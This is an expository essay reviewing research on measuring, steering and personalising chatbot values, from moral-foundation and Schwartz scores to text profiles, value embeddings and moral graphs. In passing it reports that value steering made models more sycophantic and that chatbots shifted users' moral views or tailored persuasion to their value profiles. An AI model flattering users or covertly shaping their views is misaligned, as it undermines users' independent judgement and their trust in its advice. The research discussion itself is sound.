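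The averages cover the seven values that were common enough in the posts, and the gains vary a lot between values. For Qwen3, the gain was 60.66 for security and 5.35 for power. Conformity moved in the wrong direction by 2 to 4 points in all three models, although its survey ratings had fallen as intended. It was also among the hardest values to move with persona prompts. Nie and colleagues found that statements about actions carried over better than statements about restraint or deference, and most people would describe conformity as restraint or deference.

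Some of the gain could come from a general change in tone. If lowering a value made a model blame everybody a bit more, that would count as a success on every value for which blame is usually the expected verdict. The experiment only lowered values, using a separate add-on to the model for each. A company that wanted to raise tradition and lower achievement by particular amounts would have to train a new add-on, and the study doesn't show that the values would change by those amounts.

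### What steering costs in ability

Pushing a model's internal state along a value direction also disturbs the other information encoded there. Researchers usually check for this damage with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to law.

| Method | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, −20% push | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 62.3% |
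| Ten features, −20% push | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| ConVA without its gate | Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| ConVA with its gate | Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 45.5% |

The first two rows come from Yu and colleagues. In the 11 models they checked, steering along a single direction lowered scores by at most 2.25 points with pushes of up to 20%. At 40%, two base models lost about five points. The reassuring result for the chatbot version of Qwen3 means nothing, because its score before any steering was 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and could hardly fall further.

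ConVA without its gate brought Llama 2 close to guessing. This suggests that the strong pushes behind its success with prose do a lot of damage, and that the model stays useful mainly because the gate turns them off for unrelated questions. But the gate leaves them on for questions that involve the value. Someone who asks about euthanasia needs accurate facts about palliative care as well as an answer that fits their values. The exam can't show whether those facts survive, because Jin and colleagues deliberately tested subjects they considered unrelated to values. (One of them was business ethics.)

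Exams don't measure other side effects. Yu and colleagues say they didn't thoroughly check whether moral steering changes how often a model refuses requests or how biased or toxic its answers are.

Because safe pushes are limited in size, correcting for spillover also reduces how far the model can move along the intended value. Suppose a developer limits pushes to 20% of the state's length, and the loyalty and authority directions have a cosine of 0.7. Without correction, the model can move 20% along loyalty, but it also moves 14% along authority. With correction, it moves only 14% along loyalty and stays where it was on authority. If the target calls for more loyalty and equally less authority, the model can move no more than about 8% on each, however the developer combines the two directions.

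## Whose scores should set the target

A developer who can reliably steer a chatbot's values still has to choose which values to aim for. Yao and colleagues, who built Value FULCRA, suggest three sources for a target. Experts such as sociologists could choose values that they expect to reduce social risks. A developer could copy a country's averages from a large survey, such as the European Social Survey. Or each user could fill in one of Schwartz's questionnaires and get a chatbot with matching scores. Yao and colleagues see it as an advantage that one set of axes can represent all three kinds of target, but they don't say who should choose among them.

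### Expert choice

Leaving the target to experts assumes that they know which values a chatbot ought to express. A sociologist can explain how a religious community tends to see a teenager who wants to leave it, but has no special knowledge of whether a chatbot should put tradition or independence first in its advice.

The choice matters more because chatbots can change their users' values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of GPT-4o to follow deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the outcome, and another to follow utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone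 again.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than people who had talked to the utilitarian one. The utilitarian chatbot's group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

People may partly have remembered arguments about particular cases, because the dilemmas were the same each time. Memory is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas and then rated 11 policies that weren't part of the conversations. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, and this made them less willing to vote for any of the 11, from abortion freedom to compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues think such people see endorsing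 a change as morally riskier than leaving things alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect on the policy ratings. An expert who sets a chatbot's values therefore also influences the values of people who never chose that expert.

### National averages

Copying a country's average scores takes the choice of target away from experts. It requires scores that are comparable between countries, which is doubtful for small differences, and it assumes that an average describes the people it comes from.

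Suppose half of a population scores 5 on care and 2 on authority, and the other half scores 3 on care and 5 on authority. The average is (4, 3.5), which describes nobody. A nurse asks a chatbot whether to obey a senior doctor who has ordered her to continue a painful treatment that the patient wants to stop. The care-first half would tell her to refuse, and the authority-first half would tell her to obey. If the chatbot's target is the average, it puts care slightly ahead of authority, so it would probably give the care-first answer with less conviction rather than a compromise.

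The average is still the best single vector for minimizing the mean squared distance to users. Its squared distance from every user is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. If the developer chose the care-first vector instead, the squared distance would be 0 for half the users and 2² + 3² = 13 for the other half, for an average of 6.5. But the average fits minorities worse than majorities. If the care-first group makes up 60% of the population, the average moves to (4.2, 3.2), and its squared distance is 2.08 from the majority and 4.68 from the minority. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* identifies the same problem in ordinary training, where a single consensus objective can push minority perspectives aside.

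The developer has other options, and they serve different forms of pluralistic alignment.

| Policy, with two equal groups | Average squared distance from the user | Form of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| One target at the average | 3.25 | None |
| One target per group, all users in the right group | 0 | Steerable |
| One target per group, a quarter of users in the wrong group | 3.25 | Steerable |
| Each answer at random from one of the two groups | 6.5 | Distributional |

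Group targets are best when the chatbot can correctly identify a user's group. Once it misidentifies more than a quarter of users, a single middle target would serve users better on average. Reproducing the population's spread of values suits simulated surveys, but it is the worst policy for someone who wants advice, because half the answers reflect the opposing group's values.

An Overton-pluralistic answer has no single position, so the distance measure doesn't apply to it. The nurse would read why some people think she should refuse and why others think she should obey, and decide for herself. That seems the best response when the chatbot knows nothing about her, though it won't satisfy a user who wants a verdict.

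People in the same country differ a great deal, though real populations rarely split into two camps. Atari and colleagues report standard deviations alongside the national averages, so we can compare the differences between the 19 countries with the differences within them.

| Foundation | Standard deviation of the national averages | Typical standard deviation within a country | Share of variance between countries |
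|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.31 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Equality | 0.32 | 0.93 | 10% |
| Proportionality | 0.29 | 0.67 | 15% |
| Loyalty | 0.40 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Authority | 0.35 | 0.74 | 18% |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.81 | 31% |

Most of the variation is between people in the same country. If a developer gave every user the 19-country average on loyalty, the typical error would be about 0.92 points. Giving each user their own country's average would reduce it only to 0.83. Even these figures may overstate the effect of nationality, because Japan alone accounts for roughly half of the variance between countries on care and authority, and its low scores may partly reflect response style.

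How much a national target helps depends on the pair of countries. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen French person scores higher on loyalty than a randomly chosen Swiss person about 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A randomly chosen Egyptian scores higher on purity than a randomly chosen Irish person about 93% of the time. National defaults could be reasonable for a few large gaps like this one. For the rest, a company would do better to use the same default in every country and let users change it.

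Country isn't always the most informative grouping either. In the same data, religion (Christian, Muslim or not religious) explained 46% of the variance in purity, more than country did, but only 8% of the variance in care, less than country did. Religion and country overlap, since most of the Muslims in the sample probably lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Developers are likely to use countries because surveys report results by country, but that is a poor reason to give religious and non-religious people in the same country the same target.

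### From "is" to "ought"

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whose scores should set the target. If 80% of a country's people give authority a 5, it doesn't follow that a chatbot there should defer to authority. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "a chatbot should express the values that most of its users hold", which no questionnaire can establish. David Hume argued more generally that statements about how things are don't by themselves imply statements about how they ought to be.

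The extra premise is also open to doubt. A survey in most countries in 1850 would probably have found wide support for keeping women from voting, but few people today think a chatbot built then should have argued for it. People may also endorse authority strongly because their government punishes those who don't.

Researchers who use these scales mostly accept the distinction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, stress that Schwartz's values are descriptive and not inherently good or bad. *Model vs. User* (2026) treats the choice of orientation as having no unique correct answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) adds that optimising for any fixed list of values may overrepresent some moral outlooks, so developers make a moral choice in picking the axes.

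A defender of value targets can grant all of this and reply that the authority comes from people's choices, and that the psychological scales only provide a vocabulary for expressing them. On this view, if a user answers a questionnaire and asks for a chatbot that follows the result, the target is legitimate because the user chose it, just as a request for short answers is. A national target is legitimate for the same reason if citizens vote for it.

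This is a good reply, but it justifies fewer targets than it seems to. It doesn't cover targets from the European Social Survey, because respondents described themselves and weren't asked how a chatbot should advise their neighbours. Someone can value tradition highly in their own life and still want a neutral chatbot. A vote would fix that, but it would bring back the averaging problem, since voters would have to choose between the care-first vector, the authority-first vector and a compromise that matches nobody.

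Consenting to a set of scores also doesn't mean consenting to everything that follows from them. Marta and Ines could both accept a care target of 4.5 without agreeing to the moral weight the chatbot gives a chicken.

A target also affects people who had no say in it. Ziems and colleagues call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. Patients never use the model, but the notes affect them, their families and their insurers. If a doctor sets the model to match her own values, her consent does not cover her patients.

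Lyu and colleagues' results raise a further problem for democratic targets. If a chatbot moves its users toward the views it expresses, a later survey or vote will partly measure the chatbot's influence. A country that updated its target every few years could end up confirming whatever the developer chose first. To guard against this, a government could hold the vote before deployment, or compare the views of heavy users with those of people who don't use the chatbot.

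### A person's own scores

Personal targets have the clearest claim to consent and avoid averaging over people. They also address an unfairness in chatbots, which judge breaches of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently than Americans do on average. A user who cares about those foundations therefore has to argue against the default every time.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested personal targets using real people's scores. They gave the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire to a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans and kept 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and someone asks for advice.

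Their method weights the user's value scores by their relevance to each question. A language model rates how relevant each of the 19 values is (0, 0.5 or 1), and the system multiplies this by how far the user's score for that value is above or below their own average. Suppose a user is thinking of leaving a secure job to start a business, and she scores 0.9 above her average on stimulation, 0.4 above on achievement and 0.7 below on security. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.7. The system then prompts the chatbot to emphasise stimulation and achievement and to give security less weight.

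A judge model rated which values each answer expressed, and the researchers correlated the ranking of those values with the ranking in the user's profile.

| What Llama 3.1 8B had to work with | Rank correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 scores | 0.292 |
| The values relevant to the question | 0.372 |
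| The relevant values, plus a fine-tuned add-on for each | 0.522 |

The second row is the most useful for choosing a source of targets. Four facts about a person's background gave almost no improvement, and the same was true of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.067 against 0.064). Guessing a user's target from stereotypes, such as those about gender, may add error. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o predicted men would score higher than women on conformity and tradition, while real men and women barely differed.

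The improvement for personal scores is less impressive when people judge the answers. In a check with 51 participants, answers written with the relevant values in the prompt scored 4.62 out of 6 for emphasis on those values, against 4.44 without personalization. The participants rated only which values the answers expressed, so the study doesn't show that the owners of the profiles would have liked the answers or acted more wisely on them. Personalization also worked least well for people who put power and achievement first, probably because those values conflict with the models' cooperative tendencies. It may therefore help most where the user and the chatbot already agree.

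A more basic worry is that the system mentions security less to the woman with the secure job because her profile shows she tends not to think about it. A good friend might mention it more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that the instruction to play down such values improved the match, so the same instruction makes the chatbot both more like the user and less likely to correct her. Steering can make this worse whatever the target. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models toward 15 different values, and every one made the models more validating and sycophantic.

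One remedy is to use the profile to choose the order and wording of an answer, but not which considerations to leave out. The chatbot could start with the excitement of the new business and still ask how many months of rent she has saved. This would lower her rank correlation score, which suggests a perfect match is the wrong goal for advice.

### Persuasion matched to foundations

A value profile that helps a chatbot advise a person also helps it persuade them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this and think a better method can't separate the two uses. They want companies to obtain informed, revocable consent before using a value profile and to tell users when the chatbot has tailored content to their values.

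Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested this kind of persuasion. They assigned 2,877 American adults to either a short chat with GPT-4o or no chat. Everyone had filled in a moral foundations questionnaire, and the chatbot used each person's scores to tailor its argument for transgender rights. In the study's illustrations, the argument for someone who cares most about authority cites medical associations' guidelines, while the one for someone who cares most about purity appeals to religious teaching about human dignity.

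Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Warmth toward transgender people rose by about 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, most estimates were too small to distinguish from zero, though more than half the participants had dropped out by then. Nobody had an untailored chat, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the foundations. In an exploratory analysis, chats that matched a person's foundations more closely were associated with larger immediate gains, but people who were already open to the argument may have had smoother conversations.

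Whatever one thinks of the cause, everyone in the experiment got a different argument for the same conclusion. A chatbot like this targets each user's values in how it argues, but someone else has chosen the conclusion. A user who noticed only that the chatbot seemed to understand them could not tell it from one that was helping them think.

Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* reports that studies commonly find individualized messages work better. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports experiments in which highly customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies on both sides. The evidence on chatbots is thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025)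 found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

The accuracy of the profile may explain part of the disagreement. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people in *Red, blue, and morally alike*. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's measured top value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policy. Messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. The common advice to talk to conservatives about purity may therefore fail with many of them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for donation appeals. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while messages personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse.

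So far, matching arguments to people's moral foundations seems to give a small advantage to someone with accurate scores and a disadvantage to someone who guesses, so the completed questionnaires need protection. A company that holds millions of them, collected so that its chatbot could give better advice, is in the best position to use them for advertising or politics. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that had had information about its user's values for years.

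### Limits on every target

Some answers should be ruled out no matter who sets the target. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, 2025) trained Llama 2 on 154 different distributions of Schwartz values and found that some values were associated with more harmful behaviour. Its proposed fix is a prompt that tells the model to disregard the values linked to a given risk, which is simple but also removes part of what the user asked for.

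Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, limit the answers a chatbot may give rather than the values it may express. In their example, a person with traditional religious convictions argues against legalizing same-sex marriage. They think a chatbot may voice that position for a user who asks for it, but may not demean gay people while doing so. A demeaning answer and an acceptable one could both score +1 on tradition, so no setting on that axis would separate them. For a common standard, Shen and colleagues use UNESCO's global citizenship principles, which include human rights and respect for diversity.

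Researchers built about 11,000 controversial topics with matching value personas and had one language model make them more pointed until a chatbot gave a harmful answer. They then trained open models on corrected answers. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmfulness | Faithfulness to the persona |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Harmful persona, no extra training | 0.57 | 0.79 |
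| Trained to imitate corrected answers | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Also trained to prefer them to the originals | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The limit reduces faithfulness somewhat, but much less than ignoring the persona does. We can infer little about ordinary users from the harm figures, because the sharpened personas are extreme. One is the commander of a paramilitary heritage group who regards compromise as betrayal.

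The UNESCO principles aren't neutral either. A user who rejects equal rights for gay people on religious grounds will see them as somebody else's value target, and be partly right. The best argument for a limit is that it protects people who never agreed to the user's target, such as a gay man whom the chatbot would otherwise insult when answering someone else. That argument supports a short list of limits on how an answer treats other people, but not a ban on conservative conclusions.

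Shen and colleagues also trained a version with two settings that users can adjust, safety and faithfulness to the persona. They argue that the model at its lowest safety setting is no more harmful than the original. But the original Llama scored 0.57 for harmfulness with these personas, so a safety setting that users can turn down that far doesn't protect other people. A company that wanted to protect them would have to lock the safety setting and let users adjust only faithfulness.

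## Describing values without a fixed set of dimensions

All the targets discussed so far use axes that psychologists chose in advance. Other researchers do not fix the axes beforehand. They describe values as free text, as positions in a large space that a neural network learns, as a long list collected from real conversations, or as cards that people write in interviews and then compare.

Take a hospice nurse, Ruth, who asks a chatbot how to respond to a patient who has raised assisted dying. Suppose these are her MFQ-2 scores:

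| Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

A text profile of her might read:

> She puts relief from pain first. She won't help end a life herself because she thinks life is sacred, but she accepts that a patient with a clear mind may decide otherwise, and she would refer them to a colleague. She worries about patients who ask because they feel they are a burden. She wants to know what the law allows before she answers.

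A chatbot can infer from the scores that suffering and purity both matter a lot to Ruth, but another nurse with the same six scores might refuse to refer anyone. The chatbot can learn from the text whether Ruth would refer patients. The text also includes two concerns that the scores don't capture, about feeling like a burden and about the law. But someone has to write it, and the hospice can't average it with the profiles of 200 other nurses.

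### Profiles in plain language

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a language model write a description of a person's values from their past ratings. Suppose Ruth has judged a dozen actions as moral, immoral or dependent on context. One model, the encoder, reads some of her judgements and describes the values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, predicts her answer to a new question using only this description. The researchers trained the decoder but not the encoder, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both might have produced profiles that predict well but mean little to a human reader.

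They tested the method on six collections of ratings. The four large ones covered American opinion surveys (OpinionQA), hate speech, toxicity in chatbot conversations, and moral judgements. They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half. For comparison, they trained decoders that were given the rater's past ratings directly, a list of demographic facts, or no information about the rater.

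The measure was the decoder's loss, a penalty that grows as the decoder gives less probability to the answer the person chose. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the loss. For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with past ratings and 0.85 with a profile written from those ratings, the profile keeps 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, of the usable information in the ratings.

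In the real data, past ratings predicted best on all four large collections, and the best profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' usable information. Demographic facts mostly added little, except on OpinionQA, where they beat the profiles because party affiliation predicts political opinions so well.

That exception matters because OpinionQA is the only large collection of the four that covers what people think on public questions. The collection of moral judgements does not record people's opinions, since each "rater" in it is a value, right or duty. In OpinionQA, a list of background facts was more useful than a description of values.

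The researchers also sorted raters into groups that shared one profile, to give some idea of how many dimensions a description needs. For toxicity, two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. One of the two described high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity, so the free-text profiles came close to a single scale from tolerant to sensitive. For OpinionQA, two profiles kept 51% and divided the raters largely into liberals and conservatives. Hate speech and moral judgements were harder to compress. A short list of dimensions can therefore work well on some subjects, but the best list for toxicity does not match Schwartz's values or the moral foundations.

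Users can read a text profile and change it, which is probably its main advantage. In one example from Sorensen and colleagues, about refusing a vaccine, the decoder gave a 92% chance of "moral" with a profile about individual liberty and a 94% chance of "immoral" with one about the collective good. To check that the wording matters, they had a language model match two profiles to two sets of predicted answers. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection, against 50% for guessing. Since a model did the matching, this doesn't show that the raters would recognise themselves in their profiles, which the researchers leave for later work.

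The encoder can also guess wrong, because different values can lead to the same ratings. If Ruth rates assisted dying as immoral, she may think life is sacred, or she may fear that relatives will pressure disabled patients. Ratings of chatbot answers are an especially poor source of information about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons users gave for preferring one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. One of the small collections that Sorensen and colleagues used comes from the same dataset, and its shared profiles were about things like whether the rater appreciates simplicity. If a company wrote profiles from its users' thumbs-up clicks, they might describe the writing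 style users prefer instead of their values.

### A map without named axes

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) that six, ten or nineteen dimensions are too few to capture the values in a language model. Their system, UniVaR, converts answers into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists.

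They started from 87 values in established lists, including Schwartz's, and had language models write questions that bring out each one, such as whether you would put your own needs or your community's first. After filtering and paraphrasing, they had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages and put to 15 models. They translated the answers back into English so that the language itself would not be a clue. They then trained the network on pairs of answer sets to place two sets close together if they came from the same model and language, and far apart if they didn't.

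The researchers tested UniVaR by using its embeddings to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best general-purpose text embedding. The gap was smaller with a second method, which trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, at 18.7% against 11.8%. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, so it doesn't seem to rely mainly on writing style.

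The embeddings also produce a plausible map. Chinese, Japanese and Korean answers lie near one another, as do German, French and Spanish ones, while English answers lie apart from those in the other European languages. For example, two distant points came from ChatGPT's answers on vaccination, which stressed freedom of choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese.

A Schwartz vector would probably show that difference too, as self-direction against conformity or security. The researchers found that UniVaR, an embedding trained on value questions, distinguishes models better than general text embeddings do. They didn't compare it with Schwartz scores for the same answers, so their results don't show whether its extra dimensions capture differences in values that ten scores would miss.

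The embedding is much harder to read than scores on named dimensions. None of its numbers has a name, so people can interpret a distance only by reading the answers at both ends. Ruth couldn't look at her position and correct it. She also doesn't have a position yet, because Cahyawijaya and colleagues built the map from language models' answers and didn't place any people on it.

### Values collected from conversations

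*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studies the values that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, expresses in its responses to users. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. They then used a Claude model to name the values in each conversation, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape the response. For example, if a user complains about a mismatched role at work and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

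The researchers found 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. They grouped Claude's values by similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all occurrences. The most common single values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Three quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time, among them "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

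Huang and colleagues' list of values includes a counterpart for every Schwartz value, but few established lists of human values cover epistemic concerns such as logical coherence. A developer who audited a chatbot with Schwartz scores alone would therefore learn little about a large share of the values it expresses.

The long list also separates values that a short one merges, such as personal, team, learner and patient autonomy. Ruth's question is about patient autonomy, and a self-direction score wouldn't show whether she would defend a patient's right to decide as firmly as her own.

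The values Claude expresses also depend heavily on the conversation. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in about 20% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. A single vector of a chatbot's values is therefore partly an average over its users.

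Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but accepting a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one independently. Claude labelled its own conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be inclined to find helpfulness in them. The list also reflects one company's product in one week, and nobody could make an equivalent list for a new model until people were using it. For Ruth, the main limitation is that the study describes the chatbot in detail but its users only in outline. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded only values that users stated outright, and found none in more than half of the conversations.

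### Cards that people compare

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that words like "justice" or "authority" are too vague to guide a model. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that you can have an intimate conversation there. Only the second criterion expresses a value.

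They write each value on a card that lists what a person pays attention to when acting on it. Three of their sample cards could be called honesty, but one is about the limits of the evidence, another is about how the listener might misinterpret the words, and the third is about whether the speaker feels true to herself. Ruth's card for this conversation might list fears that the patient hasn't mentioned, signs that relatives are pressing for a decision, and pain that the staff could still treat.

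Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed them about what matters in answering it. If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer could ask about choices they had made or a person they admired. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

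GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which someone moves from one card to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow to the wiser card. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. The median participant took 15 minutes.

To find the best card for a context, they used PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Each card passes its score along its arrows, so an arrow from a strong card counts for more. With the usual settings, and before rescaling,

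score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (scores received from other cards)

Suppose cards B and C each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. B and C score 0.15, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.41, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 = 0.49. D scores highest, although it receives only one arrow and A receives two.

The researchers hoped that this would favour people with relevant experience, and some evidence suggests it did. The card "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among women who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Of all participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card's final position was fair.

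The stories are the weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been judging the storytelling as well as the values. Showing some of them the reverse story, from the supposedly wiser card to the other, would help separate these effects. PageRank makes the problem worse because a single arrow can decide the winner, as it does for D in the example.

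Unlike a profile, the moral graph gives one answer for everybody. If most participants thought a card about informed choice was wiser than one about the sanctity of life, a chatbot using the graph would follow the first card with Ruth too. The researchers showed how a prompted GPT-4 could look up the right card during a conversation, but they didn't train a model on the cards.

### The five descriptions compared

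| | Foundation or Schwartz scores | Text profile | UniVaR | Values in the Wild | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person provides | 21 to 57 questionnaire answers | A few past ratings, or their own text | Nothing | Ordinary conversations | An interview of about 15 minutes |
| Can the user read and correct it? | Yes, with some explanation | Yes | No | Readable, but mostly about the chatbot | Yes for their own card, no for the final ranking |
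| Can we compare two people? | Yes, if the questionnaire works the same way for both | Indirectly | Only models so far | Not from the published list | Only by whether they share a card |
| Can it steer a model? | Yes, with modest precision | It changes predicted ratings | Untested | Untested | With prompts; training untested |
| Evidence across cultures | Dozens of countries, but averages are hard to compare | English profiles only | 25 languages, models only | One company's users, English labels | United States only |

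Scores are best for comparing people. Zhang and colleagues could sort World Values Survey respondents into five types because everyone had the same ten numbers. They could not have run the same analysis directly on 95,000 paragraphs of free text. The largest type, 37.1% of respondents, scored high on stimulation and self-direction. Another 24.4% scored fairly low on everything, which may reflect a response style rather than a set of values. The study's names for the ten values are also doubtful.

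Two text profiles can still be compared indirectly. A company could run the decoder on 100 questions with Ruth's profile and again with a colleague's, then count how often the predicted answers differ. This has the advantage of using actual questions, but the count depends on which questions the company picks and is affected by the decoder's mistakes.

Letting users correct a description of their values helps less if they defer to it. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study in which a language model inferred people's scores on 19 Schwartz values from their casual chats. The inferred score matched the person's questionnaire score exactly for 30.1% of the values and was within one point, on a six-point scale, for 63.6%. If both scores were random, these figures would be about 17% and 44%. The model also treated silence on a topic as a sign that the person didn't value it. Its explanation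 was so fluent that one participant began to doubt his own view, and several others noticed the same danger. Users may find it harder to dispute a profile written in confident prose than a number on a chart. Asking them to write the first draft would reduce this risk but require more effort.

### Testing scores against stated priorities

No study yet seems to have described the same people by scores, text and cards and compared the results. The closest is an October 2026 study by Yao and colleagues, a group that includes three of the Value FULCRA researchers. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in the 21-portrait Schwartz questionnaire. The participants then picked questions they considered realistic and revealing of their culture. For each question, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote an answer.

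When a participant ranked one Schwartz value above another for a question, the researchers checked whether the participant's questionnaire scores put the same value first. They did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Other people's scores matched less often the more they differed from the participant's own, so the scores carry some information about a person, but very little about which value that person puts first in a given case.

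The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the questionnaire was short and a language model translated the values participants had selected into Schwartz's ten. Any mistakes it made would push the result toward 50%. Even so, this was the developer's ideal situation, in which the same person supplies both the scores and the judgements.

Part of the explanation is that participants' priorities change with the subject, while a single vector ranks values in the same order on every subject. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 versus 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 versus 0.115).

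A language model judged that participants' answers to a question fitted the priorities they had stated for it in 95.3% of cases. This does not settle whether stated priorities work better than the questionnaire, because participants had just ranked those values and then written an answer to go with them. The judging was also lenient. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5% of the answers still counted as a fit, so the order of those two values accounts for only about 11 percentage points.

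Stated priorities were most similar among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, so they may carry over to related questions. One compromise would be a separate Schwartz vector for each of the study's 15 topics, which would keep the familiar axes and allow for the reversals. But this would take 150 numbers per person, and nobody has shown that people can supply them reliably.

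The study is evidence against scores that ignore context, but not necessarily for free text. A general paragraph about Ruth could fail in the same way if it said that she respects rules when she respects them at work but not at home.

### Text for acting, scores for checking

Scores and text have different strengths, so combining them is attractive. A chatbot would use a text profile, which the user can edit, to decide how to answer. A separate evaluator would score the answers on named dimensions, and the company would publish the averages. Ruth's answer would take account of her willingness to refer patients. A regulator could check whether nurses who score high on purity get systematically different advice from other nurses, which would be impractical with thousands of paragraphs of text.

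Kim and colleagues built something similar for texts rather than users. They trained an embedding space that covers Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, duties and rights, and linked the theories through 274 reference points for common situations, such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom. They also compiled 407 values, duties and rights in plain language. But they measured and steered models with broad named values because people can understand and control these, and they accepted that some of them overlap.

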